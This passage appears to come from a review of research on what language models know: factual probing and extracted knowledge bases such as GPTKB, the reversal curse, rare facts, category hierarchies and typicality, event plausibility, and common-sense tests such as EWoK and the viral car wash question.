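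In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), Kassner and Schütze edited LAMA's prompts. They first added a negation, changing "Birds can ___" to "Birds cannot ___", and found that the models hardly distinguished the two. BERT might fill both blanks with "fly". They also put a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", which easily led the models to the wrong answer. They added misleading words only to questions that the larger BERT had already answered correctly, so the new mistakes couldn't be due to not knowing the fact.

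Both failures make sense given how the models learned. The two bird prompts share almost all their words, and "fly" is a likely word near "birds" in either case. Words also tend to recur within a passage, so a word that has just appeared is often a good guess. The negated prompts are a slightly odd test because "Birds cannot ___" has thousands of right answers, but "fly" is still wrong. These results concern models from 2018 and 2019 that were not trained to follow instructions, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots.

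### Asking a model for its own database

LAMA can only find facts that somebody thought to ask about. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used a model's answers to decide what to ask next. They first asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for triples about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. They then asked for triples about each named thing in the answers, such as MIT, where Bush worked, and continued this way for ten rounds. This took 27 hours and cost $3,500. They called the result GPTKB, and the project has since repeated the process with newer models.

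| Version | Model | Triples | Judged true | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 31%, and a further 61% plausible | A second language model reading five search results |
| v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 75% | The same |
| 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 94.5% | People using web search, on 200 triples |

The improvement is partly real. In a smaller trial with about 20,000 entities per model, web pages confirmed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples but 78% of those from the larger GPT-4o. However, much of the last step in the table, from 75% to 94.5%, comes from a change in the information given to the judges. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) gave every entity its own identifier and a short description. Version 2.0 has 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", and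 nobody can check a fact about one of them without knowing which university it belongs to. Their companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), reports that an automatic judge marked 92.8% of triples true with the descriptions and 80.0% without them. The 80.0% is the better comparison with version 1.5, which had no descriptions.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, put the cost of the second version of GPTKB at $14,000. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) collected 50 of its triples that they couldn't verify and found that 32 had the wrong object, usually something related to the right one. GPT-4.1 had named William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of an Ohio congressional district. The United States had 32% of the 63,000 cities in the knowledge base and China 2.7%, an imbalance that the researchers'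 English prompts probably increased.

The entries were also inconsistent. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, but only 8,000 of the 318,000 marriage triples in the first GPTKB had a matching entry in the other direction. In version 1.5, the share was 16%. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for the missing entry in 100 of these marriages. The model gave the right spouse in 9% of cases, gave no answer in 13%, and made up an answer in the rest.

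GPTKB contains what a model produces when asked, true or false, so it is a poor guide to what the model doesn't know. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), which presents a tool for extracting a database from any model, describes the result as a lower bound on what the model holds. The judges' verdicts also depend on what is on the web. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles from memory, then confirmed 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims about subjects that Wikipedia covers, refuted 1.2%, and could not verify the remaining 30.5%. Some of the unverifiable claims are presumably true facts that few people have written about, and some are inventions that nobody has contradicted.

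The models used to build GPTKB accept images, so it doesn't show what models can learn from text alone. Its triples are mostly about people, places and works, though, and text is the obvious source for facts such as who married whom. That reasoning doesn't extend to ordinary facts that people seldom write down.

### The reversal curse

The one-sided marriages fit a failure that Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a year before the first GPTKB. A model that learns "A is B" from its training text doesn't automatically learn "B is A".

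They invented people and wrote short facts about them, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 versions of each fact and trained GPT-3 further on them. Because GPT-3 learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, training on the sentence about Barrington raises

P("A Journey Through Time" | "Daphne Barrington is the director of").

To answer "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?", however, the model needs a high value for

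P("Daphne Barrington" | "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is").

The title never came before the name in training, so the model never had to predict the name from the title. A model can accurately estimate the probability that the title follows the name without accurately estimating the probability that the name follows the title. Bayes' rule can't convert one probability into the other, because the two orderings are different events.

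When the training sentences put the name first, the largest GPT-3 reproduced the description word for word from the name 50.0% of the time, but it never produced the name from the description. When the description came first, it produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. In the reverse direction, the model didn't favor the right answer. In one run, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random one, or roughly 1 in 35,000 against 1 in 29,000. Bigger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders made no difference.

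The curse also seems to affect real facts. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it succeeded 79% of the time, but when they gave it the parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name her son. Much more text starts with Cruise and then mentions his mother than the reverse. This experiment is weaker evidence than the first, because the researchers couldn't see GPT-4's training data and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without that training showed the same gap.

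Changing what a model has to predict helps it recall reversed facts, as expected if the direction of prediction causes the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also argues for this cause. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learned by filling in blanks, got about 80% of the reversed facts right, while Llama got none. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the training data and raised a small model's accuracy from near zero to 50%.

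It is less clear that such models learn the fact as a single thing. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that reversal works only if the model has to predict the first entity during training. Their probes suggest that the model then stores the two directions as separate entries. Studies reviewed in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also indicate that reading text in both directions isn't enough for reversal.

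Even trillions of tokens of text may state many facts in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to Zipf's law, by which a few names and phrases make up much of any text and most are very rare. They propose training on each passage a second time with the order of its words reversed but the names left intact.

### Rare facts

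A fact that appears only a few times in the training text is hard for a model to learn in any direction. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned the entities in a question and its answer. Models were more likely to answer correctly when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to be competitive on them. Giving the model a relevant document along with the question reduced its dependence on the training text.

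*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), lists rare, specialised, cultural and time-sensitive facts as persistent failures. But the 2022 estimate assumed that a wrong answer meant a missing fact, which now looks doubtful.

### Storing a fact, retrieving it and using it

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can retrieve it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, sampling eight responses to each prompt. The score for a prompt q is

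g(q) = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses).

In this test, a fact counts as stored if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of two prompts that give the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears. It counts as known only if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four ordinary questions about it, two in the passage's direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two in reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

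GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to retrieve between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer immediately. The storage figure may be slightly too high because about 100 words of context can narrow down an answer, though the researchers tried to leave out facts that a model could guess. Increasing model size mainly improved storage. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model hadn't stored fell from 85% with one billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion, while retrieval failures became more common.

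The strongest models do worse on rare facts than on popular ones largely because they have more trouble retrieving them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly retrieve 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. All of these facts are on Wikipedia, though, and models may not have learned the many facts that are much more obscure.

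Reversed questions are still harder, but by much less than they were for GPT-3 with invented people. GPT-5 retrieved 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the passage's direction and 74% when it was reversed. Unlike the facts about the invented Daphne Barrington, Wikipedia's facts also appear elsewhere on the web, often in the other order. When Calderon and colleagues made the questions multiple-choice, the reversed ones were no harder than the others. This result doesn't establish their conclusion that the models have the link in both directions and fail only to recall it. With "Tom Cruise" among the options, a model can go from Cruise to his mother and check that the name matches, which takes only the direction it already has.

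Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between questions that kept Wikipedia's wording and more natural versions, and none showed a significant effect on overall scores. By contrast, Petroni and colleagues had found in 2019 that some templates worked better than others, even for the same relation. Even when overall scores are similar, a model could still get different facts right with each wording.

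Open-ended requests produce much less stable results, even without any rewording. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) ran GPTKB's method ten times with identical settings to extract what GPT-4.1-mini had stored about ancient Babylon. Any two runs shared only about a third of their named entities, although 58% of entities had a close match in meaning. Well-known entities came up more consistently than obscure ones. Prompting in other languages changed the results more, and extraction in Italian, German and French hadn't finished after 96 hours because the model kept producing new variants of the same names.

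Models retrieve more facts when they can write intermediate text before they answer, which developers call thinking. With thinking, the facts that the strongest models had stored but couldn't retrieve fell to 11–12% of all facts tested, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions narrowed from 9 points to 2. In models designed to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't retrieve directly, and only 5–20% of those they hadn't stored. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking mostly helps a model find what it has stored. On reversed questions, a model could also list likely people and check each one in the direction it has stored, as a person might run through actors of the right age and try to remember their mothers. That would depend just as much on stored facts, but it would be inference as well as retrieval.

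A model can store a fact without inferring what follows from it, as the reversal curse shows. In Berglund and colleagues' experiments, models could say who directed "A Journey Through Time" when the prompt included "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", but training on that sentence didn't lead them to make the same inference.

Editing experiments test this more directly. Researchers alter a model's parameters to change its answer to a question, then check whether its other answers change to match. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* describes edits that changed the forward answer but not the reverse answer. After such an edit, a model might give Lyon as the capital of France but, when asked about Paris, still answer that it is the capital of France.

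## What language models know about categories

A fact about what kind of thing something is should have many more implications than an edited fact about a capital city. For example, anyone who learns that a puffin is a bird can conclude that it is an animal, has feathers and hatched from an egg.

### Hypernymy, inheritance and typicality

Linguists call the "is a" relation between kinds hypernymy. "Bird" is a hypernym of "robin", and so is "animal", because birds are animals. Property inheritance is the inference that a kind has the properties of the kinds above it, so robins breathe because animals do. Some properties have exceptions. Most birds fly, for example, but penguins don't. Typicality is how good an example of its kind something is. A penguin is as much a bird as a robin is, but people rate the robin as more typical. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch collected ratings like these in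 the 1970s and found that people considered an orange a more typical fruit than a squash.

A system can have one of these without the others. WordNet lists both robins and penguins under birds but doesn't record which is the better example, so it has hypernymy without typicality. Vectors built from word counts might place "robin" closer to "bird" than "penguin" is, which resembles typicality. But closeness is symmetric, so it can't show that robins are birds while birds needn't be robins. A model may also be trained on many statements that robins are birds and still not infer what follows when a new species is identified as a bird.

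Qin and colleagues found that most of the recent open models they tested did well on plain questions about hypernymy, such as whether a cat is an animal. This held for models trained with and without images. However, the wrong categories in the test were so remote that a model could reject them with only a rough knowledge of cats.

### Whether an invented animal inherits properties

In *COMPS*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) tested finer distinctions. They started from lists of properties that people had written for everyday things and filled in what was missing, such as "can breathe", which people had listed for only 6 of the 152 animals. They then made 49,280 sentence pairs in which a property belongs to one thing but not the other, so guessing would score 50%. For example, a model should give "can fly" a higher probability after "An owl" than after "An ostrich".

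Researchers tested whether 22 language models, including BERT and GPT-2, could match properties to the things that have them. To test whether a model links stripes to zebras, for instance, they compared zebras with horses, deer and giraffes, and with a randomly chosen animal, a bat. On average, the models chose correctly 68.4% of the time, and they did much better when the wrong answer was random than when it was similar to the right one. The best model, GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, chose correctly against all four kinds of wrong answer for only 53% of items, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

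Misra and colleagues then used invented animals, so that a model couldn't rely on memorised phrases like "owls can fly". In the hardest versions, they added a distractor, a second invented animal of a different kind.

| Version | Example of the right sentence | Wrong sentence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real animals | An owl can fly. | An ostrich can fly. | 67.1% |
| Invented animal | A wug is an owl. Therefore, a wug can fly. | The same, with "ostrich" for "owl" | 68.9% |
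| Distractor first | A dax is an ostrich. A wug is an owl. Therefore, a wug can fly. | The same, ending "a dax can fly" | 59.2% |
| Distractor in between | A wug is an owl. A dax is an ostrich. Therefore, a wug can fly. | The same, ending "a dax can fly" | 47.2% |

The 68.9% may not reflect inheritance, because a model can reach that score by associating "owl" with "fly". When there is a distractor, the right and wrong sentences both mention an owl and an ostrich, so that association no longer helps. The model has to keep track of which invented word goes with which bird. With the distractor in between, the models did no better than chance.

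Inheritance can't explain some of the models' correct answers about invented animals either. If a model wrongly judges ostriches more likely to fly than owls, it should make the same mistake about invented animals described as kinds of ostrich or owl. Yet when models got the real animals wrong, they still got the invented ones right 41.3% of the time.

Larger models that predict text from left to right did worse with the distractor in between. GPT-J scored about 24% on the items it had got right with real animals. This is far below chance, so GPT-J was usually giving the property to whichever invented animal was mentioned last. In a smaller test, every GPT-3 model also scored below chance, including the one with 175 billion parameters.

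These results come from models from 2022 and earlier, which received no instructions or examples. Misra and colleagues acknowledged that examples might help, and they didn't test how well people do with the distractors. A model that writes out intermediate steps would probably handle the wug sentences easily. The failures are therefore better evidence of the shortcuts those models took than of a limit on what models can learn from text.

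The gap between knowing a category and using it persisted in the newer open models that Qin and colleagues tested in 2025. They asked questions about written scene descriptions and replaced the object in each question with a broader category, so a question about a dog might become one about a mammal. Most of the text-only models did worse on these questions than the versions of them later trained on images, though the two usually did about equally well on direct questions about categories.

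### Categories as directions

If a model has learned a hierarchy of categories, researchers may be able to find it in the model's vectors. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) examines the last step of prediction, where the model has one vector for the text so far and one for each token in its vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies the matching entries of the token's vector and the text's vector and adds up the products (the dot product). The token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score.

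Adding a vector for "animal" to the vector for the text should make every animal word more probable. It shouldn't make "dog" more probable relative to "eagle", because both are animals. So all animal words must have the same dot product with the animal vector, and other words should have a dot product of zero. Here is an invented example with three dimensions, where the vectors for the categories are animal = (2, 0, 0), mammal = (2, 1, 0) and dog = (2, 1, 1):

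| Word | Its vector | Dot product with animal | With mammal | With dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, 1) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| cat | (2, 1, −5) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| eagle | (2, −4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| table | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector to the text's vector raises the scores of "dog", "cat" and "eagle" by 4 each and doesn't change the score of "table". This multiplies the odds of "dog" against "table" by e⁴, or about 55, and leaves the odds of "dog" against "eagle" the same.

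The difference mammal − animal, which is (0, 1, 0), separates mammals from other animals. Its dot product with the animal vector is zero, so the two are at right angles. Likewise, dog − mammal, which is (0, 0, 1), is at right angles to the mammal vector. Park and colleagues proved that this must hold whenever such vectors exist. If they were not at right angles, steering a model towards animals in general would also steer it towards or away from mammals in particular.

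Real vectors fit the pattern only approximately. The researchers estimated a vector for each of 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet in Gemma-2B, a small Google model whose vectors have 2,048 dimensions. They used 70% of each category's words to estimate its vector and tested the vector on the rest. For the nouns, the remaining words' dot products with their category's vector were close to the predicted values, and those of random words were close to zero. Adding the direction from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06 on average, although individual pairs often moved by more than 1. Llama-3 8B gave similar results.

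#### Whether the right angles mean anything

Before measuring any angles, Park and colleagues rescaled the token vectors so that they spread out equally in all directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this step, arguing that it makes almost any two vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly perpendicular. The post reports similar pictures from categories made of random objects, and even from untrained random vectors.

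Park replied with a control that shuffles the vectors among the words, so that "mammal" becomes an arbitrary collection. The shuffled categories also produced right angles at first, because every word in "mammal" is also in "animal". The researchers then estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of words, which breaks that overlap. After that change, only the real categories still produced right angles. The control answers the objection about right angles well, but it doesn't answer a similar objection to the paper's claim that sibling categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a solid shape, since random categories do that too.

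The right angles may nevertheless have a simple cause. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words close together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often than their overall frequencies would predict. In their fitted curve for organisms, each extra step between two words in the hierarchy cuts this association to less than a third. They showed mathematically that vectors learned from such counts will separate broad categories before narrower ones, for example plants from animals, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order both in vectors computed from counts and in Gemma 2B.

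They also built vectors from the fitted curve alone and ran Park and colleagues' test on them. These vectors were nearly at right angles too. A much larger version of the table of counts for tea, coffee and dog would therefore contain this geometry without any mechanism for hierarchy. This is good evidence that a model can learn the geometry from text alone, but it makes the geometry weak evidence that a model reasons with categories.

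#### Whether models use the directions

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether models use these directions by editing representations in their intermediate layers. Given the text "Paris is part of", they subtracted a direction for "part of France" from the representation of Paris and added one for "part of Germany". The edit succeeded if Germany became more probable than France. They also checked whether the directions could identify the right parent category without editing. For places, they developed the method on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa, so the method couldn't simply memorise the answers.

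In Llama 3.1 8B, the method identified the right parent category in 75% of cases and steered the model's answer in 56%, averaged over places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Random directions almost never worked. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, however, it identified 80% of parents but steered only 12% of answers. The information was present, but the model's predictions hardly depended on those directions. In some cases, changing only something's direct parent also changed the model's predictions about higher categories. Many edits to facts fail to spread in this way.

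The directions can also give wrong categories. For Llama 3.1 8B, they correctly placed dolphins among cetaceans, but then placed them among fish instead of mammals. Sakata and colleagues kept only relations that the model had got right in multiple-choice questions, so the mistake probably comes from the method rather than from what the model had learned.

### Comparing models' categories with people's

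WordNet is a reference work, and its hierarchy doesn't necessarily match how people think of animals or tools. Two groups compared models with people directly. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, gave people and models the same tasks. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared models' vectors with ratings that psychologists, including Rosch, published in the 1970s.

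| | Suresh and colleagues | Shani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 15 tools and 15 reptiles or amphibians | 1,049 items in 34 categories |
| Models | Mainly GPT-3, plus two of Google's FLAN models | More than 40 models that outsiders can inspect, with up to 72 billion parameters |
| Evidence from the models | Their answers | Their vectors |
| What the researchers measured | Whether similarities between items stay the same across tasks | Whether groups of items match people's categories, and whether closeness to the category name matches typicality |
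| Main result | Stable for people, much less so for models | Broad agreement on categories, weak agreement on typicality |

#### Stability across tasks

Suresh and colleagues compared the results of three tasks. Dutch-speaking students in Belgium had listed the features of each thing, one group of Americans chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and a separate group of Americans rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. For each task, the researchers placed the 30 things on a map with similar things close together, then measured how much of the variation in distances each pair of maps shared. The maps shared 96% for features and choices, 84% for features and ratings, and 72% for choices and ratings, despite the differences in task, language and country.

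GPT-3's maps agreed less with one another, and the map from its ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in either of the other two. But its maps from features and choices matched at 72%, the same as the weakest human pairing, so much of the inconsistency came from asking GPT-3 to rate similarity numerically. The human maps also pooled many people's answers, which averages out individual quirks. Having models write out their reasoning first brought their answers closer to people's, but made only some models more consistent across tasks.

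GPT-3's lists of features also depended on how the researchers asked. When it wrote the lists itself, it made 786 links between a thing and a feature. When the researchers asked it whether each of the 17,400 possible combinations was true, it answered yes to 7,845. Leaving features out isn't necessarily unique to models, since the people whose lists Misra and colleagues used also left out that most animals breathe.

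#### Categories and typicality

Shani and colleagues used a program to group the items using only a model's vectors. They compared the groups with people's categories on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors models give words before taking context into account, and about 0.55 for those at each model's best layer.

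To test typicality, they measured how close the vector for each item, such as "robin", was to the vector for its category, such as "bird", and compared the results with people's ratings. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models. It was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that predict text from left to right, as chatbots do. The layers that sorted items into categories best matched people's typicality ratings less closely than the input vectors did.

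The weak correlations show that closeness between word vectors is a poor guide to typicality, but a model might still answer correctly if asked whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird. Suresh and colleagues found that different ways of measuring the same model gave different pictures of its categories.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more efficiently than people do, at the expense of nuance. They scored each set of groups by adding how much information it carries about individual items to how widely the vectors spread within a group. Lower scores were more efficient, and people's categories scored worse than the models' groups. This comparison favours the models, though, because the sorting program chooses groups that keep the spread small, while people didn't use a model's vectors to form their categories.

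#### Newer and larger models

Model size made little difference in Shani and colleagues' tests. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 on categories, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Older methods that give each word a single fixed vector came close to current models. During the training of OLMo, an open model with seven billion parameters, the score reached about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps and then rose slowly. Broad categories seem to be among the easier things to learn from text.

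Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' vectors, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Suresh and colleagues' result on stability is more likely to be out of date, because it rests mostly on GPT-3 and on a rating task that later models, with much more training in following instructions, may handle better. Repeating their three tasks on a current text-only model such as GLM-5.3 would show whether its categories still change with the question.

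## Common sense about events and everyday conditions

Knowledge of categories covers what things are like. Common sense also takes in what can happen to them, what usually happens, and what has to be true for a plan to work. These are separate abilities, and a model may have one without another:

- Telling possible events from impossible ones. A teacher can buy a laptop, but a laptop can't buy a teacher.
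- Telling likely events from unlikely ones. A boy could tutor his nanny, but it usually goes the other way.
- Noticing a condition that nobody has stated. Someone who wants to use a car wash has to bring the car.

### Impossible events and unlikely ones

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) covers five models from 2018 to 2023 that had learned only by predicting words. The oldest was BERT and the largest was MPT, with 30 billion parameters. The researchers made sentence pairs by swapping two nouns, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences contain the same words, so neither can score higher just because its words are more common.

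When the reversed sentence described something impossible, the models picked the sensible sentence in 93–98% of pairs, and people's average ratings favored it every time. When the reversed sentence was only unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", the models got 74–84% of pairs right and people got 95%. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even MPT, at 84%, did worse than people.

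A simple rule would be enough to spot most of the impossible events, since buyers are alive and laptops aren't. An older statistical program, which scored only how well nouns suit a verb, got 90% of the pairs with impossible events right but did no better than chance on those with unlikely events. To test whether the difference between living and lifeless things explained the whole result, Kauf and colleagues used another set of pairs, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", in which both sentences have a living subject and a lifeless object. The models scored 86–93% and people 99%, so unlikely events were harder for the models even when that difference couldn't help.

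Some of the models' errors are excusable. For example, the researchers had labelled "The orderly assisted the dentist" as the sensible version, but people's ratings slightly favoured the reverse. However, most of the models also got "The craftsman taught the trainee" wrong, which people had no trouble with. This kind of common sense is hard to learn from text because writers report surprising events more readily than ordinary ones.

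These scores come from comparing two sentences, and a single sentence's probability is much less informative. The models tended to give a sentence and its reversal similar scores, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95, because the two share their words. Replacing the main words with synonyms hardly changed people's ratings (a correlation of 0.90) but changed the models' scores a lot (0.56 at best).

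#### When the impossible word fits the topic

In all of these pairs, the better sentence described a typical event. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared impossible events with possible but odd ones. One of its sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends with either "guest", which is odd but possible, or "medication", which fits the topic but is impossible. On pairs like this, every model tested scored at or below chance, in English and in Mandarin. The models did much better when the impossible word was unrelated to the topic, such as "stamp".

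Michaelov and colleagues ran the same pairs on Pythia, a family of open models that researchers can examine at many points during training. On most comparisons the models improved as they trained, and the largest ended up best. But on "guest" against "medication", none of the ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, ever rose above chance.

This is strong evidence that the models' predictions rely on topic, but weaker evidence about what the models know. Writers would almost never use either ending, so ranking the two correctly would barely improve a model's predictions. People's likelihood ratings also do little to distinguish such unlikely events. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that people can tell impossible events from inconceivable ones but rate both as having almost no chance of happening.

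Models' internal representations seem to hold more information than their word probabilities show. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that these representations reflect people's judgements of how plausible events are. Kauf and colleagues trained probes to separate sensible sentences from senseless ones. For impossible events, probes on the models' later layers did as well as probes trained on people's ratings.

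### What went wrong with the older benchmarks

Around 2019, researchers built several large multiple-choice tests of common sense. HellaSwag gives a short passage and four possible next sentences. PIQA has about 21,000 questions about everyday actions and what objects are good for. WinoGrande has sentences with a blank that either of two people or things could fill. When HellaSwag appeared, BERT got less than half of it right, while people got about 95%. By 2023 GPT-4 had caught up with people, and the test could no longer distinguish between the best models.

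HellaSwag was difficult partly because its developers used software to write the wrong endings and kept those that the models of 2019 misclassified. The endings are also wrong for different reasons. In one item that Michaelov and colleagues discuss, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The right answer is that she "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again", because that is what happened in the source video. She could also have got into a bathtub with the dog, but that ending counts as wrong. A model can therefore do well by picking the most typical ending without distinguishing possible endings from impossible ones.

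These tests share other problems. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) argues that researchers built many of them ad hoc, and cites evidence that models pass by picking up statistical quirks in a test's training questions. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) adds that test questions leak into training data and that many benchmarks lack a consistent human baseline. A score of 95% may therefore reflect common sense, memorized questions or patterns specific to the test.

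### Testing one concept at a time

A good test should require a model to use the situation it has just read about. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, did this for single concepts such as "left of", "friend" or "transparent". Every item has two contexts and two target sentences:

- Context 1: The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left.
- Context 2: The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right.
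- Target 1: The piano is right of Ali.
- Target 2: The piano is left of Ali.

A model gets full marks only if

P(target 1 | context 1) > P(target 1 | context 2) and P(target 2 | context 2) > P(target 2 | context 1).

Each comparison keeps the target sentence the same and changes only the context, so a model's score doesn't rise just because it gives "left" a higher probability than "right". Each correct comparison earns half a mark, so a model that ignores the contexts has an expected score of 50%.

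EWoK has 4,374 such items in 11 areas. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The best, a 40-billion-parameter version of Falcon, scored 80%, while people scored 95%. The models did best on social interactions, such as whether someone is helping or hindering, averaging 86%. They did worst on spatial relations, where they averaged 62% and the best model reached 75%, compared with 96% for people.

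Word association helps explain the pattern. The researchers also tried a very simple program that only measures how similar the words of a context are to the words of a target. It scored badly overall, but the parts of the test where it did better were also the parts where the language models did better. People's scores showed no such link. Replacing names, objects and places with others, which shouldn't matter, moved some models' scores by as much as seven points. (People slipped too. Many accepted that a bakery to the north of Chao is to the south once Chao turns around.)

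These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers scored them mainly by probabilities, without letting them reason first. Later work suggests that the spatial weakness is only partial. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a language model encodes some spatial relations as directions in its representations, and that these directions combine consistently. The study didn't cover movement, the hard part of the piano question.

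### The car wash question

EWoK's contexts state everything a reader needs. In February 2026 a question went viral that leaves out the fact that the car has to be at the car wash. Someone who wants to get a car washed lives 50 metres from the car wash and asks whether to walk or drive. The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking.

Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models, then put the question to 53 of them. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 11 answered "drive" when asked once, and only five did so every time when asked ten times. Most of the wrong answers recommended walking to save fuel over such a short distance. Two models from the search company Perplexity answered "drive" for a bad reason, that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. By comparison, 71.5% of 10,000 people who saw the question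 with two buttons to choose from said "drive".

#### How the preference changes with distance

A single answer doesn't show what produced it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven open-weight models leaned each way, using the score

s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive).

Six of the seven models gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive" for all six wordings of a question about a car wash 100 metres away. A positive score means that "walk" is more probable, and a score of +4.9 means that it is about 134 times as probable as "drive".

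The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same thing about going out for coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model's answer depended on the need to bring the car, its score for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance. Here are three of the models:

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it drives for coffee | Shortest at which it drives to the car wash |
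|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

In every model, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97) but was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. The hidden condition shifted the models towards driving by a roughly constant amount, and their preferences otherwise depended on the distance.

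GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that got the car wash question right, and its curve had the same shape as the others'. It needed only a small push toward driving because it had little preference for walking, even for coffee 10 metres away. Its success didn't carry over to other tests. It chose "drive" once in ten tries in Opper's version, and it came last of 14 models on the wider set of similar questions described next.

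#### Which conditions models miss

Li and colleagues wrote 142 everyday questions in which an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, points to a plan that can't work. The questions belong to their Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). They put each one to 14 models ten times. The average accuracy was 84.2%, but it varied with the kind of condition:

| Hidden condition | Example | Average accuracy |
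|---|---|---|
| An object has to be there | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or time window isn't met | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| The service isn't on offer | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| The means can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Something has to work first | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

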